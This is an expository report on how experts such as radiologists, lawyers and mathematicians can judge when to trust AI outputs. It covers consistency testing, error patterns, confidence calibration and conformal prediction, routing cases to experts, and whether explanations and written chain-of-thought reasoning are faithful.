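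A particular answer from these models still has about a 97% chance of being right. The 86% score is lower mainly because it requires getting four questions right instead of one. When the same five models answered each question four times, they were right every time on about 96% of questions, a point below their single-try score. Trying again corrected almost none of the errors made by GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the five, which was right on 97.8% of single tries and right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions.

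An expert learns little from asking a model the same question twice and getting the same answer. Rewording the question is a better test. Among the 12 best models, a model that failed on any of the four variants in a group usually failed on only one. A second model may fail on the same variant, as 15 of the 18 models did in one group about spatial reasoning.

The researchers call consistent success a model's floor and success at least once its ceiling. The ceiling was close to 100% for every model in the study. The ceiling matters to a mathematician who can check proofs quickly, because she can ask for 16 attempts and keep one that works. A radiologist who can't tell which of 16 answers is right doesn't benefit from having a right one among them, so the floor matters more to her.

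The floor also affects what an expert can safely leave unchecked. Models can fail at tasks that people find easy, and an expert who examines a difficult diagnosis closely is likely to skim the simple parts of the answer, such as the number of lesions or the side of the head. In Kelly and colleagues' study, counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest tasks, though people found them easy. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

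These results probably overstate how often models fail on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and tested the models without tools. None of the questions tested professional knowledge, so an expert can use the study as a warning about where models may fail, but not to estimate how often they will fail in her own work.

### What the errors look like

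Two models with the same score can make different mistakes. In Kelly and colleagues' study, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. About 40% of the failures they examined were near misses, such as a count that was off by one, which are hard to notice because the answer looks reasonable. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or had accepted a false premise. A lawyer might watch for the first of these two mistakes when one clause of a contract departs from the standard wording.

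An omission can be even harder to spot because there is nothing on the page to check. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which followed clinical AI through a series of decisions about each patient, found that omitted actions were the leading type of failure. The potential for harm grew as the model approached the decision to send the patient home. A doctor who knows this can spend less time rereading the model's recommendations and more time looking for missing tests or warnings.

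The same study looked at what happened after a model's first error in 150 cases. When the feedback only rejected the decision, the model fixed the error by the next step 25% of the time. It fixed the error and reached a defensible decision with nothing potentially unsafe in 15% of cases after a bare rejection, compared with 56% after a structured correction with clinical content. So a doctor who has just told a model it is wrong should check its second answer at least as carefully as the first.

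### Learning from outcomes

Experts might also learn a model's weaknesses by working with it, but the average result of experiments is not encouraging. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse when people had to choose between fixed options. It seemed to do better when they created something, such as a text or an image, but there were few such results and the difference could have been due to chance.

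*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, seems more optimistic because most of the studies reported benefits. The two reviews may not conflict. If clinicians do better with an AI than alone, that usually counts as a benefit, even if the AI would have done better without them.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practising or finding out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed included outcome feedback, where participants learned the right answer as they went along.

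Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without it. The figures show, in standard deviations, how much better (+) or worse (−) people and an AI did together than the better of the two did alone.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. People who see a model's answers and explanations can learn whether a convincing explanation usually goes with a right answer only if they also see the outcomes. But across all studies, the difference between feedback and no feedback could be zero, and neither average in the top row is clearly different from zero. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the ten papers may differ from the rest in other ways. The direction of the result stayed the same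 when Berger and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies one at a time, including whether the person or the AI was more accurate.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. According to the same paper's supplement, the tasks in the ten papers included judging beer reviews, predicting basketball games and sorting recyclable waste. A few tasks, such as screening baggage and translating computer code, were closer to professional work, but all the studies took place in a laboratory or online.

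People can also fail to learn from feedback. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw every patient's outcome and still believed in meaningless labels. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people learn poorly from late or unreliable feedback, the kind most professionals get. A lawyer, for example, can lose a case despite good advice.

Missing feedback therefore probably explains some of the disappointing results, but the size of its effect is unknown. Feedback from old cases is easy to provide, so a hospital can start using it before better evidence is available. In the earlier example of 100 scans, the radiologist and the model disagreed on ten complex ones. At that rate, she would need about 400 scans to see 40 such disagreements, and would then have to wait for the outcomes. The hospital could instead take 40 such cases from its archive and show her the confirmed diagnosis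 after each one. If the model was right on only 12, she could be fairly confident that it is right less than half the time in such disagreements. She should also know the model's usual error rate, because the practice cases alone would make it seem worse than it is.

Using a tool can also teach experts about their own mistakes rather than the tool's. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that checked clinicians' decisions during visits and marked possible problems in yellow or red. Over time, fewer visits received a red mark at the first check, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the system pointed them out. This learning is valuable, but it wouldn't help clinicians recognise a false alarm.

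### Teaching error patterns

A faster approach is to find a model's weak spots in advance and teach them. General instruction on how AI fails is not enough, as Qazi's physicians showed. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied a more specific method, which groups a model's errors by type, describes each type in words and teaches people to avoid the model there. They use two measures to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching:

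coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

In the hospital's test, the model made 200 errors, 50 of them on adults who had had brain surgery. "Adults after brain surgery" has a coverage of 50/200 = 25% and an error ratio of 50/50 = 1. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 scans showed some abnormality, and the model was wrong on 160 of those. "Any abnormal scan" would then cover 80% of the errors, but its error ratio would be only 160/440 = 0.36. A radiologist who ignored the model on all those scans would reject 440 correct answers.

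Neither measure accounts for the expert's own accuracy. If the radiologists had been right on only 40% of the scans taken after surgery, they would still have done better to follow a model that was right on half of them. So a lesson about a model's weaknesses should also show how often experts are right on the same cases.

An earlier attempt by Mozannar and colleagues to teach such patterns improved people's accuracy with an image-recognition model but not with a language model. Stringham and colleagues found two likely reasons. First, automatic methods often missed patterns that the researchers already knew were there. Second, the earlier study measured only whether people's final answers were right, and a person who correctly distrusts the model may still be unable to solve the problem. In Stringham and colleagues' user study, teaching helped people predict when the model would fail but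 didn't improve their final answers.

This result is more promising for experts than for lay people, because an expert who sets aside a model's answer often has a good answer of her own. But Stringham and colleagues used school mathematics and multiple-choice exam questions, so the method still needs a trial with professionals on their own cases.

Better models may also have fewer failure patterns to teach users. Among the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five types, which together covered 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one such type, which covered 11%. If a model's remaining errors are scattered over many types of case, a short list of warnings will not cover most of them.

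### When the model changes

An expert's knowledge of a model can become outdated when the developer updates the model. In Kelly and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5.1 passed the strict consistency test on 33% of the groups of spatial questions, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 74%. On reasoning and language, the figure rose only from 82% to 83%. An expert who had learned to distrust the older version on spatial questions would now reject many more right answers, even if everything she had been told about that version was true.

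A model's settings also affect how consistent it is. When the researchers switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, which limits how much the model works through a problem before answering, its consistency score fell from 98% to 55% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 70% to 67% on vision. A hospital that lowers this setting to save money could change where its model fails without changing the model. Users can also be moved to a different model without choosing it. Before the researchers ran their final tests, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was sending requests for it to a newer model.

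An update can raise a model's average score while making it worse on some types of case. Suppose an update raises the model's score on the hospital's 1,000 scans from 800 to 850. It may have corrected 90 old errors and introduced 40 new ones, some on scans where the radiologists had learned to rely on the model. The hospital can find the new errors only by rerunning the same scans and comparing the old and new answers one by one. It should do this before putting the new version into use, then correct the fact sheet and tell the radiologists which old warnings no longer apply.

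The test scans also have to stay out of the model's training data, or a new version could score well on them without having improved. Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of their 544 questions private for this reason.

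## Confidence signals and how experts use them

A confidence signal gives each answer its own figure, such as "bleed, 90%", whereas a breakdown by type of case gives the radiologist the same figure for every scan taken after brain surgery. The signal could show her which answers to check, if the figures are accurate and wrong answers tend to get lower ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are right. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 78 are right, it is overconfident by 12 percentage points. To get one figure for all of a model's answers, researchers sort them into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band and average the gaps:

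expected calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share right|

If the same model gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 66 are right, the gap in that band is 6 points, and the expected calibration error is (12 + 6) / 2 = 9 points, or 0.09. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so this 0.09 mixes overconfidence in one band with underconfidence in the other. It also depends on where the researchers draw the bands. For that reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score, which needs no bands:

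Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. In the first band, each of the 78 right answers adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each of the 22 wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average over the 100 answers is 0.186. If the model had stated 78% confidence each time, it would have scored 0.172. Correcting the overconfidence lowers the score only slightly, because most of the score comes from the model's failure to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

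A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help an expert find its errors. Suppose two models each diagnose 100 scans, with many possible diagnoses, and get 80 right. The first gives 80% confidence every time. The second gives 95% on 80 scans, of which it gets 76 right, and 20% on the other 20, of which it gets 4 right. Both have a calibration error of zero. But a radiologist who has time to check only 20 answers can expect to find just 4 of the first model's 20 errors, because all its answers have the same confidence. With the second model, she can check the 20 low-confidence answers and find 16 errors.

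The second model has better discrimination. Researchers usually measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first model's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second's is 0.875. Yona, Geva and Matias found that published values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85 (*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, 2026). They argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, much less by getting better at recognising what they don't know. If so, a newer model will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be no easier to spot.

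### Where the figure comes from

Language models write in tokens (words or parts of words) and calculate a probability for each possible next token. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues turned these probabilities into a confidence signal. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 1. If A has a probability of 0.45 and the other three letters have 0.15 between them, the confidence in A is 0.45/0.60 = 75%. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false".

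Token probabilities work less well as a confidence signal for a long memo, because the probability of a passage depends on its wording as well as its content. Many companies also don't release token probabilities for their leading models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues add that training on human feedback can distort the probabilities.

Users can get a stated confidence from any model by asking for a figure from 0 to 100 with its answer. But the model generates that number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the figure may reflect how the user phrased the request. Some models also give nearly the same high figure every time, which does little to help users tell which answers are more reliable.

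Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten say "bleed", the confidence in "bleed" is 70%. Semantic entropy, a refinement for free text, groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they are spread:

entropy = −sum over groups of *p* × log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in a group. Ten identical answers give 0, a nine-to-one split gives 0.47 and an even split gives 1. Yona and colleagues cite an average AUC of 0.79 for this method across 30 combinations of model and task. It costs several times as much as a single answer, and it misses any mistake that the model makes consistently. In Kelly and colleagues' study of easy questions, the best model repeated nearly all its errors.

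Asking different models catches some of those consistent mistakes. If three models are each right on 80% of two-option questions and their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time. A unanimous answer is therefore right 98.5% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, a unanimous answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as one model's answer.

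Real models are somewhere in between. Luis Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models from six companies on 41 finance questions. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by at least four of the six. A provisional regrading lowered this to 14%. The errors were still correlated, but the size of the correlation depends heavily on how strict the grading is.

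### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers instead of a single answer with a confidence score. A hospital chooses how often the list should contain the right answer, say 90% of the time, and the method makes the list long enough to meet that target.

It needs a set of past cases with known answers. Suppose the hospital has 99 such scans. For each one, the hospital records the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, then ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest. The cutoff is the probability at position (*n* + 1) × coverage, rounded up, where *n* is the number of past cases. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or the 90th probability, which might be 15%. For each new scan, the tool lists every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%. If the model gives 55% to a bleed, 30% to calcium and 10% to a tumour, the list is "bleed or calcium".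 If it gives 92% to a bleed, the list is just "bleed".

A new scan of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so the chance that the correct diagnosis is on the list is at least 90%. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are not well calibrated, but poor probabilities make the lists longer.

But the guarantee covers only the average over all scans. If the list contains the right diagnosis for 855 of 900 routine scans and 45 of 100 complex ones, coverage is 90% overall, but 95% for routine scans and 45% for complex ones. For the same reason, a list with a single diagnosis is not necessarily right 90% of the time. The hospital can calculate a separate limit for each type of scan, but it needs at least nine past cases of a type to promise 90% coverage. With the 12 children in its local test, the limit would be the lowest of the 12 figures,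 so one unusual case could make every child's list much longer. The guarantee also fails if new scans differ from the old ones, for instance because they come from a new scanner. The method is harder to apply to open-ended work such as a legal memo, which has no fixed list of possible answers.

### How well calibrated current models are

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. The questions covered spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Guessing among four options with 25% confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 on average, and five models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model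 from the same generation as one of the two best, scored 0.367. A hospital that switches to a cheaper model in the same family therefore can't assume that the confidence figures still mean the same thing.

In mathematics, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured calibration on filling gaps in proofs. The expected calibration error was 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and higher for the other models. At its highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008, so a mathematician could have relied on its confidence at that level much more than the overall figure suggests. Gemini 3.1's error at the highest level was still 0.12.

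Luis Sánchez's finance test covers more recent models, though newer versions have replaced both models in the table. Each model had to find its answers in a folder that also contained many irrelevant documents. It answered each of the 41 questions three times and stated its confidence.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90–100% | 81 | 94% | 89% |
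| Claude Fable 5 | 80–89% | 26 | 85% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | below 80% | 11 | 56% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90–100% | 118 | 98% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | below 90% | 5 | 82% | 20% |

An analyst who checked every answer with less than 90% confidence would check 37 of Fable 5's answers and find 14 of its 23 errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, she would check only 5 answers and find 4 of its 26 errors. Low confidence from GPT-5.6 Sol is a strong sign of an error, but it is so rare that most errors occur without it. The true gaps are probably smaller than the table shows, because the automatic grader marked some right answers wrong when their format was unexpected, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million".

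The worst published calibration figures come from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a deliberately difficult test of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. It uses a version of calibration error that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. When the exam first appeared, every model had an error above 80%. In February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the error was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 49% for GPT-5 Pro.

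These figures exaggerate how overconfident the models would be in ordinary work. The exam's makers kept only questions that leading models had failed or answered no better than chance, so a model whose confidence is reasonable for difficult questions in general will look overconfident on these. An investigation by the research group FutureHouse also suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If so, some of the confident answers that were marked wrong were correct.

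A model can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a factual knowledge test that measures hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. Gemini 4 Carbon has one of the lowest rates, at 4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. A low rate alone is weak evidence that a model is useful, because a model can achieve one by declining most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, probably reaches its rate of 8% this way.

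### Passing cases to the expert

A hospital can use confidence to divide the work, accepting the model's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and passing the other cases to an expert. This is called routing or deferral, and it depends on discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and had an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. For every 1,000 questions, an expert would have to answer 390 that the model had right, as well as most of those it had wrong. With an AUC of 0.85, the expert would still have to answer about 210 that it had right.

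The best threshold also depends on who receives the cases. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. The hospital has tested a general radiologist and a specialist in brain imaging on the same scans.

| Model's confidence | Scans | Model right | General radiologist right | Specialist right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 475 | 450 | 465 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 210 | 264 |
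| 60% | 200 | 120 | 140 | 160 |

The model alone gets 835 scans right. If the general radiologist takes only the scans where the model has 60% confidence, the total rises to 475 + 240 + 140 = 855. If she also takes those with 80% confidence, it falls to 825, which is worse than leaving every scan to the model. The specialist should take both groups, which brings the total to 475 + 264 + 160 = 899. So the hospital should set the threshold between 60% and 80% for the general radiologist and between 80% and 95% for the specialist.

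Even one threshold per expert may be too crude, because the model isn't necessarily least confident on the cases where the expert does better. In the hospital's local test, the radiologists did better than the model on scans taken after brain surgery. Those scans should go to a radiologist even when the model's confidence is 80%, unless the hospital has shown that the 80% is accurate for that type of scan. The general radiologist reads 200 scans to get 20 more right, or ten per extra correct answer, and the hospital has to decide whether that is worth her time, just as it decides whether a check is worthwhile. It should also audit some of the high-confidence answers that no expert sees, since GPT-5.6 Sol made most of its errors in high-confidence answers.

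*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports how experienced quiz players handled a similar choice. In one part of the tournament, AI agents could answer for a team without its approval, but the team could mute an agent for the rest of the game. Teams muted agents more often on topics where AI was weak, such as music. Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, and these teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73% of the muting came later than it should have, when an agent's wrong answers might already have lost the team points. The players had to discover the agents' weaknesses during play, whereas a hospital can test an AI tool for weaknesses before using it.

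### How people use the signals

Most people who use a language model don't see its internal confidence and have to judge its answers from its words. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this with 301 participants in the US, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects. The participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' own token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. Participants generally thought the models more accurate than they were. Longer explanations raised their estimates further but didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

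The researchers then had the models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and the participants adjusted their estimates accordingly. In the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, the participants' calibration and discrimination were both better. But their final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Experts may gain more from such warnings, and from lessons about a model's weak spots.

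A confidence figure can also change how sure people are of themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect persisted after the AI was gone, and feedback only partly reduced it. If a radiologist sees "bleed, 95%" before she considers how sure she is, the figure may therefore influence her own confidence. She can avoid this by noting her confidence before she sees the AI's.

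When several models give advice, their confidence scores may not be comparable. In another part of Gor and colleagues' tournament, teams gave their own answer, saw answers from two AI agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different people had built the agents, so the same score didn't mean the same thing from both.

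When players revised an answer, they cited the scores in only 2.2% of decisions and were right in 52.3% of those, compared with 92.4% when they cited their own knowledge. They cited agreement between the two agents in 54.8% of decisions and were right every time. Agreement isn't always reliable, though, because the agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, and teams then gave up a correct answer of their own more than 10% of the time. The signals also were not assigned at random, so players may have turned to the scores only when they had nothing better to go on.

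Prediction sets don't require users to interpret a percentage, but the best-known experiments on them tested members of the public. In 2024, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that people classified images and text more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. The varying length probably helped by showing which cases were difficult. That year, Dongping Zhang and colleagues found that sets were no better than the model's single best answer for labelling easy images, but somewhat better for images unlike the model's training data. A radiologist might use a set differently, since she may know of a diagnosis that isn't on the list. Neither experiment can show whether she would still think of that diagnosis after seeing the list.

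The best evidence about professionals comes from a trial of a warning signal with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave them six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a rating and traffic light for each piece of advice. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. In the researchers' earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points, but the two trials used different models and physicians, so we can't conclude that the signal would undo half of that harm.

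According to the plan registered on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the advice, and the tool averaged the ratings to set the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was between that and 100%, and green only if all three models gave 100%. If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

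GPT-5.1 was therefore both the adviser and one of the three raters. This overlap matters less in this trial than it would in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors. GPT-5.1 could recognise a planted error as something it would not have written, but it might well approve its own mistake, and the other two models might share that mistake, so the light may be less reliable with natural errors. Natural errors would also be much rarer than three in six, so a larger share of the red lights would be false alarms.

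The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, because the same physicians saw both. The figure was the same for every case, so it could make physicians more cautious in general but couldn't show them which advice to doubt. If it produced most of the gain, a hospital could get most of the benefit from one line of text. Separating the two effects would require two more groups, one with only the figure and one with only the light, and separate results for right and wrong advice.

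## What makes an explanation good for a particular user

An expert may be able to tell from a confidence figure which answers to doubt, but not why. Designers add explanations to supply the reasons, which people want for different purposes. For example, if a tool examines a photograph of a dark patch of skin on a man's back and reports "melanoma, 70%", four people might ask why.

| Who asks | Their question | What would answer it |
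|---|---|---|
| The tool's developer | Does the model respond to the right things? | The parts of many photographs that change its output, including any that have nothing to do with skin |
| The dermatologist | Is this a melanoma? | Signs she can look for herself, including any that point to something else |
| The patient | Should I have it cut out? | What the result means, how sure the doctors are and what could happen if he waits |
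| An auditor, after a complaint | Who was responsible for the decision? | The model version, what the screen showed, and who accepted or overrode the answer |

No single text, however long, could serve all four. The developer is looking for faults, which appear as patterns across thousands of photographs, while the dermatologist is deciding about one patient. The auditor needs a record that nobody has changed since the decision. The patient needs an explanation that adapts to his questions. A chart of how much colour and shape contributed to the 70% would interest the developer, but it wouldn't help the patient choose between surgery and waiting.

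Software can do some of the work of adapting an explanation to its user. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes a system that takes one prediction, with one set of figures for what influenced it, and writes separate accounts for a clinician, a patient and a data scientist. Using the same figures should stop the accounts from contradicting each other. But rewording can't add missing evidence, and figures for the influence of colour and shape don't include the risks of surgery or the name of the doctor who signed the report.

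Job titles are only a rough guide to what someone needs from an explanation. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) recommends classifying people by their goals and knowledge, and notes that a developer may act as a validator during an audit. Likewise, a dermatologist becomes an auditor when she investigates a colleague's missed melanoma. She then needs to know what the tool showed him at the time, information that wouldn't have helped her diagnose the patient.

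### Faithful, plausible and useful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the model's answer, and plausible if it looks reasonable to someone who knows the subject. For an expert deciding a case, it is useful if it helps her tell whether the answer is right. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and a broader kind of usefulness as complementary, and warns that a readable, persuasive explanation may misdescribe the model. An explanation can have any one of these qualities without the other two:

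- A printout of all the model's numerical weights would be faithful, because those are the numbers the computer uses. No dermatologist could make sense of it or check a diagnosis with it.
- "Melanoma, because the border is irregular" is plausible. But it is unfaithful if the model really responded to a ruler lying beside the lesion, and of little use if the harmless lesions she sees often have irregular borders too.
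- A model answers that a formula can never give a negative result, and rewrites the formula as a sum of squares full of ugly fractions. This looks bizarre to a mathematician, and the model may have settled on its answer before producing the fractions. But squares are never negative, so she can multiply everything out and confirm the answer.

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025) propose scoring such qualities separately for medical devices. They also require consistency, meaning that similar images should get similar explanations. They tested two kinds of heat map on synthetic mammograms with lesions in known positions. One method, which removes parts of the model to see what changes, highlighted the lesions more accurately than the other. That makes its maps more plausible, but a map can point to the lesion even if the model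 responded to something else. When the researchers changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, the heat maps changed noticeably, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. If tilting an image slightly changes the map, a doctor has reason to doubt the map, even if she has no new reason to doubt the diagnosis.

### Explanations as a way of checking the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide a case only as far as it lets them verify the answer. Its main example is a tool that predicts whether a maze has a way through. If the tool also draws the path, the user can check it much faster than she could solve the maze. She can benefit even if the tool is less accurate than she is, because she can accept the paths that work and solve the other mazes herself. However, the check can only confirm that a maze has a way through,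 since a drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none.

The same form of explanation can let a user check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If the AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the user can confirm the answer. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't confirm that a review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

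Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced such a gain. This supports the theory, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, after the results were public. Many professional cases also allow only partial checking. The dermatologist can check that a border is irregular, but she needs a biopsy to establish that the lesion is a melanoma.

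The theory fits less well when an explanation exposes a fault in the model. Fok and Weld mention a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. They expect such explanations to rarely help. Errors often stay hidden because a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Even when the reason is clearly bad, the answer may still be right, so a doctor who rejects the reason still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

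But it can be valuable to know that she should start from scratch. Suppose the dermatologist examines the lesion and puts the chance of melanoma at 20%. The model flags 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless lesions. If its warning draws on evidence she hasn't already counted, it should raise her estimate to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

If a heat map then shows that the model responded to the ruler, she should return to her earlier estimate of about 20%, because the ruler is evidence only that somebody thought the lesion worth measuring. The map should change what she believes, and perhaps how urgently she acts, even though it doesn't verify the model's answer.

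Faithfulness matters here, unlike in the maze example. A path through a maze is valid however the model found it, but if the heat map wrongly shows that the model relied on the ruler, the dermatologist dismisses a good warning. Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions and accept that explanations can help developers. A developer who sees rulers highlighted in hundreds of photographs can crop them out and retrain the model.

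### Evidence for and against several answers

Another of Fok and Weld's mazes has three exits, and the question is which is nearest. A path to one exit doesn't show that the others are further away, so Fok and Weld expect the tool to help only if it draws the shortest path to each. Diagnosis is often similar, because a sign of melanoma means little until the doctor considers what else could cause it.

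In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) bases a new design on this kind of comparison. He imagines two advisers. Bluster announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Current tools mostly work like Bluster. When Miller asked the audience at a talk, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence, though this doesn't show which adviser would lead them to better decisions.

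Miller sketches a tool for skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can then examine the other two diagnoses in the same way. Miller supports this approach with a study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept every option open did little better. Those who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

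*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes working software of this kind for skin cancer. It calculates the lists with a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log₂ (how often a sign occurs with the diagnosis / how often it occurs without it)

Suppose bleeding occurs in 60% of basal cell carcinomas and 20% of other lesions. Its weight is log₂ 3, or about +1.6, in favour of basal cell carcinoma. If a recent change of colour occurs in 10% of basal cell carcinomas and 40% of other lesions, its weight is −2, against the diagnosis. If the two signs are independent both among basal cell carcinomas and among other lesions, the weights add up to about −0.4, slightly against the diagnosis.

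Miller's contrast between giving evidence and giving recommendations has a weakness, because a doctor who adds up the weights for each diagnosis, and allows for how common each one is, ends up with the model's recommendation, including any mistakes in it. The design may still help if it makes her look at evidence against her first idea. Experimental results are mixed. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found better decisions than with recommendations but slightly more under-reliance, while *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement. Miller accepts that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may ignore it. He recommends his design for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, so it would suit diagnosing a doubtful lesion better than reading a long list of routine scans.

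### What written reasoning reveals about a model

Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and some researchers treat it as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers that used the technique. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. These included 14 of the 35 medical papers and 3 of the 13 in law and finance.

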